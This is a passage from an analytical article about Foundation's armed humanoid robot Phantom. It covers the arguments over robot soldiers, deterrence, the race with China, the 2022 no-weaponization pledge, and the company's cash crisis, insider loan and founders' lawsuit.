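Where the choice really is between a robot and a bomb, even an unreliable robot could save lives. In the earlier example, the software mistook an average of 0.9 of the 18 civilians in a building for fighters. If a bomb would kill ten of the civilians, a robot that shot everyone it flagged would kill far fewer of them.

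But the army wouldn't lose any soldiers in robot raids, so it might order many more attacks. At 0.9 civilian deaths per raid, the robots would kill more civilians than bombing would have once the army raided 12 buildings for each one it would have bombed. If the robot replaces a careful team of soldiers instead of a bomb, it could kill more civilians from the first raid.

The robot has to judge what people intend to do as well as recognize weapons. TIME gives the example of a child who runs towards a soldier with open scissors. A person knows at once that the child is hardly a threat, but software that detects sharp objects and fast movement could classify the child as one. Phantom could also hurt someone without firing. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, pointed out that a person who falls next to a baby knows how to land without hurting the baby, and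 asked whether a humanoid would.

LeBlanc expects robots to show more restraint than soldiers because robots don't feel fear or fatigue, and stress can lead soldiers to commit war crimes. This could be true of crimes that soldiers commit in panic or anger, but not of crimes that commanders order. A soldier can refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but a robot would carry it out unless its makers had found a way to prevent this.

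An army could test much of this argument by giving human soldiers and a remotely controlled robot the same orders in a mock building, with actors playing fighters and residents. It could arm the soldiers and the robot with harmless training weapons and compare how many residents each shot. Phantom's first combat missions might provide little evidence about harm to civilians, because Semafor reports that Foundation plans to start with front lines where civilians are out of reach.

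Peter Asaro, a philosopher and roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has an objection that no such test would answer. He considers the matter "a question of human dignity", because machines are not moral agents and will never understand what it means to kill someone. On this view, it would be wrong to let a robot choose its targets even if it always identified them correctly. One can reply that a bomb doesn't understand killing either, and that the person who drops it makes the moral decision. This reply works for a Phantom whose operator properly examines each target before approving the shot, but it is much weaker for a robot that decides for itself whom to shoot, because then nobody has made a decision about that particular person.

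### Would 100,000 robots prevent wars?

Pathak told Koetsier that if the US military had about 100,000 robots and could demonstrate that they worked, it would "end a lot of wars before they start". The argument has a familiar form:

1. A government starts a war when it expects to win at a price it can bear.
2. A government that saw 100,000 working American robots would expect to lose, or to pay far more.
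3. Many governments would therefore decide not to start a war.

Pathak compares the effect to that of nuclear weapons, but a country with nuclear-armed submarines can still destroy its attacker's cities after a surprise attack, while a robot army could be defeated. The enemy could jam its radio links, outnumber it or find one software flaw that all 100,000 robots share, and might even turn the robots against their owner.

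The robots would also have to work well enough to deter a rival. At the defence price of $300,000 each, 100,000 Phantoms would cost $30 billion, and a rival that had seen one fall over during a demonstration might still not consider them a threat.

Pathak and LeBlanc also describe a different kind of deterrence, in which every major power has a robot army and none has an advantage. Pathak told TIME that a cold war is "genuinely a good thing" because it makes everybody innovate quickly, and that he wants China, America and everybody else to have humanoids. This is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because if China also had 100,000 robots, the American ones would give it little reason to expect defeat.

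LeBlanc adds that a battle between robots would be "an economic conflict", which he considers an improvement. But a country that has lost its robots may still have soldiers and a reason to fight. LeBlanc accepts that attacks meant to break an enemy's morale would continue, and says they are better than firebombing people. TIME's example of such attacks is Russia's bombing of Ukraine's energy system, which left civilians without heating. A war between robots could therefore spare soldiers but still harm civilians.

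The main objection is that robots could make wars more likely, because a government that doesn't expect to lose soldiers has one less reason to avoid a fight. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities told TIME. Van Rooijen also argues that autonomous weapons lower the barrier to war, and NextGen Defense's article on Pathak's claim reports the same warning from experts.

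Drones offer some evidence for Kavanagh's argument. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, although it never sent a large ground force there. This doesn't prove that drones caused the campaign, since the government might have used crewed aircraft without them.

In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, but they retaliated less when the other side shot a drone down. Similarly, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike in June 2019 after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

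So robots could push the risk of war in both directions:

risk of escalation = number of missions × chance that each one escalates

If robots halve the chance that a mission escalates, the total risk rises by half if governments send three times as many missions, but falls by a quarter if they send one and a half times as many. Nobody has measured either effect for humanoids. The drone evidence may also make humanoids look too safe, because it mostly concerns what happens when one side loses a machine. A Phantom that entered a building to kill the people inside would give the other side much more reason to retaliate.

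### The race with China

Pathak and LeBlanc argue that the United States can't afford to wait:

1. China will build armed humanoids whatever the United States does.
2. An army without them would be at a serious disadvantage.
3. The United States should therefore build them too, and soon.

This is also one of Foundation's main sales arguments. Eric Trump made it on Fox Business, in the broadcast that credited the company with a new $24 million contract. According to Focal News, federal spending records show no such award to Foundation, only four contracts totaling $3.22 million held by its subsidiary Boardwalk.

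There is good evidence that China is interested in military humanoids. A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued that humanoids could move from supporting combat "toward primary combat", according to Baptista's September 2026 Reuters investigation. Arise News' *China eyes humanoid robots for battlefield combat as military research accelerates* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, patents, studies and other records and found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements.

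The PLA's known purchases of humanoids are small. Humanoid.guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots* lists a PLA tender from May 2025 for one humanoid, with installation and training, and another four months later for a system to help a humanoid perceive and handle objects. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had filled either order. In June 2026, the PLA also set aside roughly $300,000, the price of a single defence Phantom, to gather and label training data for humanoids. By comparison, The Next Web reports that a Chinese maker of four-legged robots, backed by the state arms company NORINCO, secured about $69 million.

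According to NextGen Defense, China's PLA demonstrated a robot that copied the movements of a soldier wearing motion sensors at an event for army cadets in Nanjing. The outlet also reports that humanoids made by the Chinese company UBTECH are due to work along the border with Vietnam. Humanoids have patrolled with police in Shenzhen and directed traffic in other Chinese cities. But copying a soldier's movements is a form of teleoperation, and directing traffic is much easier than fighting.

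Many of the most frightening videos are fake. The Next Web notes that France 24 exposed clips of a supposed Chinese humanoid army as AI-generated. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, examined two more for the German broadcaster DW. In one, robots that looked like Unitree's G1 ran across a shooting range with machine guns. An ammunition magazine vanished from one robot's rifle, another robot passed through a stack of sandbags, and some of the guns ejected no shells. The user who first posted both videos on the Chinese platform Bilibili labelled them as AI-generated, but other people shared them without the label, and one of those posts had more than 1.5 million views.

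Black Dot Research's *Does this video show a parade of armed military robots in China?* found similar faults in a video of marching robots, including banners covered in meaningless characters. The PLA itself added to the confusion in December 2025, when its Eastern Theater Command, which would lead a war over Taiwan, released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and other robots overwhelming the island's defences. The montage shows the impression the PLA wants to make, but it isn't evidence of what its robots can do.

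Russia showed a humanoid with guns years before Foundation existed. In 2017, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin posted a video of a robot called FEDOR shooting at targets with two pistols. Two years later, Russia sent one to the International Space Station for about two weeks, but it never used FEDOR as a soldier. According to The Next Web, neither Russia nor China has used humanoids in combat.

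The first premise is therefore probably right if it means that China will keep developing military humanoids. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, so the PLA can easily buy robots to experiment with. But Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that China's robotics industry depended on foreign suppliers for high-end actuators and AI processors.

The second premise has much less support. Dean Fankhauser told the BBC it was "fanciful" to think that China could fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan began today, though he said this might change in five or ten years. Even if China built good ones, the United States wouldn't necessarily need its own humanoids to stop them. A small explosive drone costing a few hundred dollars could probably destroy a $150,000 walking robot.

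Supporters can answer that if humanoids turn out to be useful, a country that starts late could take years to catch up. This risk is a good reason to fund research and a few prototypes, as the US Army is doing with its humanoid contest, but a weak reason to buy tens of thousands of robots before anyone knows whether they work.

Kavanagh also warns that if one side in the race lets its robots fire without human approval, or the other side merely suspects it, both will be tempted to stop requiring that approval. The PLA Daily article discussed robots firing on a living target after a person had verified it, which is close to what Foundation promises for Phantom. But neither country could easily check whether the other was following such a rule, because changing it might take only a software update.

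### The robot makers' pledge

Six robotics companies took the opposite position from Foundation's in an open letter in October 2022. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree wrote, "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". They also promised not to weaponize the software that makes such robots possible and not to help others do so, according to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

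The companies were mainly worried about robots that anyone can buy. Someone who wants to hurt people could attach a gun to a robot designed to inspect pipes. Police in Dallas improvised a similar weapon in 2016, when they attached explosives to a bomb disposal robot and killed a gunman who had shot five of their colleagues. De Boer writes in *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* that the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the robotics researcher Julie Carpenter have raised concerns about improvised armed robots and misuse on the battlefield.

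The promise is narrower than it sounds. Fortune (2022) reported that Stop Killer Robots had pointed out that it seemed to apply only to general-purpose robots with advanced mobility, and to their software. A company could therefore sign it and still build a tracked machine designed only to carry a gun. The signatories also wrote that they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They did not promise to refuse military customers, so they could still supply an unarmed robot to inspect an air base.

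The pledge doesn't bind other companies, even within the same group. Boston Dynamics belongs to Hyundai Motor Group, which also includes a tank manufacturer, Hyundai Rotem. Tesla didn't sign, although de Boer writes that both Tesla and Figure have sworn off weapons. Tesla didn't reply when TIME asked whether it was preparing its Optimus humanoid for military use. Within two months of the letter, Michigan Tech added to its page that a Chinese company had put a machine gun on a robot dog that a drone could drop off.

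In June 2026 the BBC still described other makers of legged robots as opposed to weaponization. But two of the signatories have changed owners. A subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics in 2022, and Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023. In 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons, which shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

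Unitree's position is the least certain. Its website presents its robots as civilian, and Steinwehr found no recent mention of weapons or military use on its social media profiles. But Unitree didn't answer DW's questions, and the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, according to The Next Web. The listing means the US government sees links between Unitree and China's military, but it doesn't show that Unitree has armed a robot or helped anyone else do so.

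Pathak rejects the pledge because he thinks refusing to arm robots is dangerous. He told the BBC that he wants more companies to follow Foundation. He argues that if Chinese makers arm their robots and American makers refuse to, only China will have a robot army, and the United States will have lost its means of deterring a war.

A country doesn't need all its robot makers to make weapons, any more than it needs every carmaker to build tanks. Anduril, Scout AI and other companies already make autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. The pledge would weaken American defence only if armed humanoids turned out to be important and the companies that signed had skills that the others couldn't hire or develop.

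Foundation also wants to put the same robot in factories and on battlefields, which creates a problem that a pure arms company doesn't have. The six companies warned in their letter that armed robots would damage public trust in all robots. If a Phantom killed a civilian in a war, workers at a car plant might reasonably object to working next to the same model.

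## The cash crisis and the founders' lawsuit

In the autumn of 2026, Foundation could not pay its roughly 80 employees on time. Pathak told them that a South Korean conglomerate was about to invest $150 million, but there was no public sign of the money by early December, when LeBlanc sued Pathak and the company.

### Synapse and the pitch of 2024

Pathak's previous company, Synapse, was a go-between for banks and financial apps. The banks held the app customers' money in large pooled accounts, and Synapse kept records of how much belonged to each customer. When it filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 and then collapsed, its records didn't match the banks'. More than 100,000 customers could not access $265 million of their money, and a court-appointed trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing. US deposit insurance didn't help them, because it pays out when a bank fails and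 none of these banks had. Synapse and Evolve, one of its main partner banks, blamed each other.

Pathak started Foundation the same month. According to PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?*, the first reports that it was raising money came out on 13 June 2024. The company was about two months old, and many Synapse customers still could not access their savings. Foundation's pitch at the time included the General Motors investment and $300 million order that GM called fabricated. LeBlanc told CNBC, in a report that NECN republished, that the company's engineering, not the marketing, was "the bedrock of what this company will be".

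Foundation still raised $11 million that summer. Co-founder Sethi's firm, Tribe Capital, led the round, so the funding is weak evidence that outside investors had looked into the GM claims and were satisfied.

### Debts before the first missed payday

Foundation was slow to pay some of its bills well before it missed a payday. It fired its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, in December 2025, six weeks before his first stock options would vest, Focal News reports. In February 2026 Jack Doan, then the company's head of people, texted Shrewsbury to apologize for a delay and said the matter still needed Pathak's approval. In July Shrewsbury asked a San Francisco court to send the dispute over $100,000 in severance and expenses to arbitration. This delay alone doesn't show that Foundation was short of money, because a company with plenty of cash can also be slow to approve a payment.

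Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, made a larger claim in August 2026, when it sued Foundation for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs. Foundation had ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro in 2025 for a plan to build 100 robots, so it had at least ordered parts for the target that Koetsier read out to Pathak that November. The order works out at $22,000 per robot from a single supplier, more than the $20,000 Foundation hopes a whole robot will eventually cost.

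LeBlanc says in his complaint that the company owes vendors and creditors about $7 million in total. He is suing the company, so the number needs checking, but Baro's claim alone accounts for more than a sixth of it. Unpaid bills can also worsen a cash shortage, because suppliers who have waited months for payment may ask for it in advance next time.

In August Foundation also ran short of cash for its payroll. Staff got their wages roughly two days late, once one of the company's earlier backers had made it a bridge loan, according to a CNBC report cited in Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). A bridge loan is meant to keep a company going until a larger investment arrives.

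Pathak later called the six months to early December "the hardest a company can face". That would put the start of the trouble around June, but in July Foundation was promoting $100 million in contracted annual revenue. Pathak also told Reuters that month that a factory for 5,000 robots a year would open in October.

It's unclear how much money Foundation had raised by then. The data firm Pitchbook lists $11 million from investors including Tribe Capital, Defined and Gaingels, according to Reuters' *S. Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026). The total is probably higher, because Foundation has since named a different firm, Vosht Capital, as its largest investor.

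### Missed paydays and lost health cover

Foundation paid its employees on 15 October but missed the 30 October payday. They were still waiting for that pay on 14 November, when CNBC first reported the story. California normally requires employers to pay wages at least twice a month, so a late payday can lead to penalties.

The company's wage bill is not public. If the average employee costs $150,000 a year, payroll for 80 people is $500,000 every half-month. Customers paying $100 million a year would cover that in less than two days, which suggests that little of the contracted revenue was arriving.

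On Friday 20 November, Foundation told staff in a memo that their health insurance had ended, backdated to October. *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes CNBC's report on the memo. Employees could stay insured for November through COBRA, a US scheme that lets people keep a workplace health plan but usually requires them to pay the full premium. Foundation promised to reimburse them and was signing up with a new provider. But a family plan typically costs more than $2,000 a month, and these employees had received no wages for five weeks. Anyone who saw a doctor in early November could also have been uninsured without knowing it.

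Foundation blamed the end of the cover on Rippling, which administered its payroll and benefits, and pointed out that its last pay run through Rippling had been in October. Rippling disputed this and referred to clients that cannot meet their payroll and benefits obligations. Both statements are consistent with the cover ending because Foundation had stopped paying, but only Foundation's financial records could confirm that.

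By 8 December staff had received some of their back pay. Maxwell reports that a spokesperson confirmed delays in three payroll periods and said the company had since paid two of them and would eventually catch up with everyone. If the three were the paydays of 30 October, mid-November and 30 November, employees were still owed about half a month's wages, and the next payday was a week away. The source of the money for the two late payrolls is unknown.

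### Base Group's offer

Pathak asked employees to wait for an investment from Base Group, a conglomerate in Seoul. In an email on 8 November, he wrote that "this is a timing issue, not an existential one for the company", according to Reuters, which saw several of his messages. Four days later he described the deal as a long-term partnership. Base would invest $150 million and set up a joint venture with Foundation to supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries.

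A Base spokesperson told Reuters only that the company was considering an investment, and did not confirm the amount. As of 22 November, the deal had not closed and neither company had disclosed any terms, according to Faisal (2026) in *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline*.

Base had probably still not paid by 7 December. That day Foundation Future Industries announced that Dmitriy Chebotarev, chief executive of Vosht Capital and "Foundation's largest investor", had joined its board. The announcement did not mention Base. If Base had bought $150 million of shares, it would almost certainly have been the largest investor, since the highest estimate of Foundation's earlier funding is $111 million. Base could still have lent the company a smaller sum, which might explain the partial back pay, but another loan from an existing investor might also explain it.

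The joint venture would do little to help production. A 3 kWh battery contains roughly 300 grams of lithium, so the batteries of 5,000 robots would need no more lithium than about 250 electric cars. If each robot used 40 kg of aluminium, at roughly $3,000 a tonne, the metal would cost $120 per robot. The actuators are the difficult and expensive parts, and Foundation would still have to find a company to turn the lithium into battery cells.

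Pathak wrote that Base's chairman, Kim Seong-jip, saw humanoids as the answer to labour shortages across Base's businesses. This motive is plausible because South Korea's workforce is shrinking. But Base also has a much larger possible supplier at home in Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics.

### Base and the Trump family

Base has done business with the Trump family since at least 2017, when a subsidiary agreed to import wine from the family's vineyard in Virginia. Kim attended President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025 and later met Eric Trump at the family's Doral golf club in Florida, according to *Base Group faces scrutiny over Trump ties* (Kang, 2026). In February 2026 Base hosted Eric Trump at its headquarters in Seoul. He also visited a site in the nearby city of Hanam that the local government was promoting for a hotel and entertainment complex.

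In 2025 Base had also paid $2 million to President Trump's holding company. The payment became public in late June 2026 through the president's annual financial disclosure, which described it as a "nonrefundable development fee" connected with a letter of intent.

At the time, Korea Aluminium, a Base affiliate, was in a dispute with the US government. The Commerce Department concluded that the company and other South Korean firms had avoided duties on Chinese-made aluminium, and issued a preliminary ruling that could raise tariffs on Korea Aluminium's exports to 105.8 percent. Base denies breaking any trade rules.

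In August three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Andy Kim, wrote to Base's chairman about the payment. They asked whether the company was trying to influence the Commerce Department or get tariff exemptions, and whether it had discussed the payment with the president, his family or their businesses. They wanted an answer by 21 August. They also argued that other companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Rolex, had received favourable treatment after gifts or donations.

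Base said the $2 million was for an unannounced golf course project. Later that month, the Trump Organization announced that it was building a course in South Korea with Base. This makes the explanation more credible, though a payment for a real golf course could still buy goodwill. In a report republished as *Trump paid $2m by South Korean company facing trade investigation* (2026), The New York Times found no evidence that the president or his family had intervened with officials for Base or Korea Aluminium.

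An investment in Foundation would benefit the Trumps less directly than the $2 million, because the money would go to the company. But Eric Trump owns Foundation shares, which could become worthless if the company fails. The senators could not have asked about the investment plan, because Reuters revealed it three months after they wrote their letter. Base did not answer Reuters' questions about the senators' concerns, and neither the Trump Organization nor Eric Trump replied to Reuters' requests for comment.

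The deal could also need government approval. A committee of US agencies reviews some foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, which might include robots for military use. Whether it would review this deal depends partly on what Base received for its money, such as a board seat or access to technical information. The Commerce Department sits on the committee, so it could be considering Base's investment and its affiliate's tariffs at the same time.

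### What $150 million would build

By the autumn Foundation had given up on building 40,000 robots in 2027. Focal News reported that its founders had spoken of moving to a larger space and producing 5,000 that year. If the MKII costs half as much to build as the MK1, each one would cost about $75,000.

| Cost per robot | Cost of 5,000 robots | Robots that $150 million would build |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000, like the MK1 | $750 million | 1,000 |
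| $75,000, half as much | $375 million | 2,000 |
| $20,000, the long-term goal | $100 million | 7,500 |

At $75,000 each, Base's money would pay for 2,000 robots, which is two fifths of the revised plan and 4 percent of the original 50,000. But Foundation would have other bills to pay first. If it cleared the $7 million of debts that LeBlanc alleges and paid 80 employees for a year, at the assumed $12 million, it would have $131 million left, enough for about 1,750 robots. Paying for the new factory's machinery and extra workers would reduce that number further.

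Even so, $150 million would pay for several times as many robots as Foundation has ever built. Leasing out 1,750 of them at $100,000 each per year would bring in up to $175 million annually to help fund more. But the company would have to find customers for that many robots, since its contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force are mainly for research and development.

### The loan for a house

On 14 November CNBC also reported that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from Foundation to buy a home. Economy Media dates the loan to 2024, but Pathak told employees that he and the company had agreed to it in August 2025, and LeBlanc's complaint gives the same date for the loan. August 2025 is very probably right, since the two men agree on it while disagreeing about so much else.

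The house is on the waterfront in Sausalito, near San Francisco. Focal News reports that court documents show Pathak was Foundation's only board member at the time and authorized the loan to himself. LeBlanc alleges that Foundation did not disclose the loan to investors, even when they asked about debt during fundraising. The company's attorneys reply that the loan was legal and that investors knew about it. Both sides could be partly right if Foundation told only some investors.

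The loan may be legal, because the US ban on personal loans to executives applies to companies listed on a stock exchange, and Foundation is private. But courts tend to look more closely at a deal when the person who approved it for the company also benefited from it. The important details are not public: the interest rate, the repayment deadline, and whether the company can claim the house if Pathak doesn't repay.

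Pathak wrote to employees that the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation". He also told them that he had invested his own money in Foundation and took only a nominal salary. He had taken the loan 14 months before the missed payday, and the shortage may have had other causes. Even so, repaying the $4.6 million in October would have kept staff paid into the following year, since it would have covered about nine half-month payrolls at the assumed $500,000 each.

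The loan also looks very large compared with the company's known funding. It equals 42 percent of the $11 million that Pitchbook lists, or 22 percent of Sacra's $21 million estimate.

### LeBlanc's dismissal and lawsuit

Pathak fired LeBlanc, then Foundation's president, on 25 November. He accused his co-founder of embezzlement, misappropriation and fraud. A week later LeBlanc sued Pathak and the company in Los Angeles County Superior Court for wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages. He denies the accusations and calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" in the complaint. No court has decided whether either man's allegations are true. Maxwell's article describes only LeBlanc's lawsuit and counter-accusations from Foundation's attorneys, although its headline has the founders suing each other.

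LeBlanc alleges that Pathak fired him in retaliation. He says he had raised the missed payroll and the house with the board, pressed Pathak to repay the loan, and asked Foundation's in-house lawyer for the loan documents. The headline of *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) presents the loan as the reason for the dismissal, but that is LeBlanc's account and the main point a court would have to decide.

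Foundation's attorneys accuse LeBlanc of using the company's money, employees and resources to promote himself, his recent book and a competing robotics company he founded. They cite more than $63,000 in charges over 16 days, including about $12,000 for flights and $12,384 for an Airbnb stay. They also allege that he charged $1.4 million in total without itemized receipts or a documented business purpose. Some of this spending reportedly occurred while Foundation was struggling to make payroll.

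The $63,000 comes to about $3,900 a day, and at that rate it would take almost a year to spend $1.4 million. The larger sum is a lot for a startup with 80 employees, and about as much as the three late payrolls would have cost. But a missing receipt doesn't prove that an expense was personal. LeBlanc was the founder who travelled to meet foreign armies, and he toured tunnels in Gaza with a Phantom in September. His calendar and bookings for the 16 days would be much better evidence than the totals.

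Both founders could be telling part of the truth, since LeBlanc may have misused company money and Pathak may have acted on it only when LeBlanc began asking about the loan. Under California's whistleblower law, an employee has to show that reporting suspected wrongdoing contributed to the dismissal. The employer can then defend itself with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. If LeBlanc's claim rests on that law, Foundation will need to show whether it began investigating his spending before or after he asked for the loan documents.

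LeBlanc also argues that Pathak had no authority to fire him, because his removal needed the unanimous approval of the board, including his own vote. Pathak's attorneys say the dismissal was legally justified. The answer presumably depends on the company's bylaws and LeBlanc's contract, and LeBlanc could win on this point even if the accusations about his spending are true.

LeBlanc says the "for cause" dismissal put his equity at risk. Startup contracts often let a company take back some shares from a founder it fires for misconduct. Wilkins describes Foundation as a $3.4 billion company, which would make each 1 percent worth $34 million on paper, more than seven times Pathak's loan. But both founders' shares could be worth nothing if Foundation ran out of money.

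On 7 December Foundation repeated that it had fired LeBlanc for cause after an internal investigation. In the same announcement, Chebotarev described the board as "unified in support of CEO Sankaet Pathak". He and the other new director, Richie Mathews, joined the board after the dismissal, so their support does not show whether the board approved the dismissal beforehand.

Mathews will oversee Foundation's finances, look for a permanent chief financial officer and lead work on a financial plan for 2027. He also wants to add independent directors and rebuild confidence among suppliers. An independent director could have questioned Pathak's loan in August 2025, when Pathak was the only person available to do so.

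Foundation also had to replace much of LeBlanc's military experience. It appointed Matt Westbrook, a shareholder who worked for the US government for 17 years, and Brian Hibbeln, a former senior Pentagon official, as special advisers on defence. In his statement, however, Pathak described the company's purpose as building "the best heavy industrial robots in the world" and did not include LeBlanc's case for sending robots to war.
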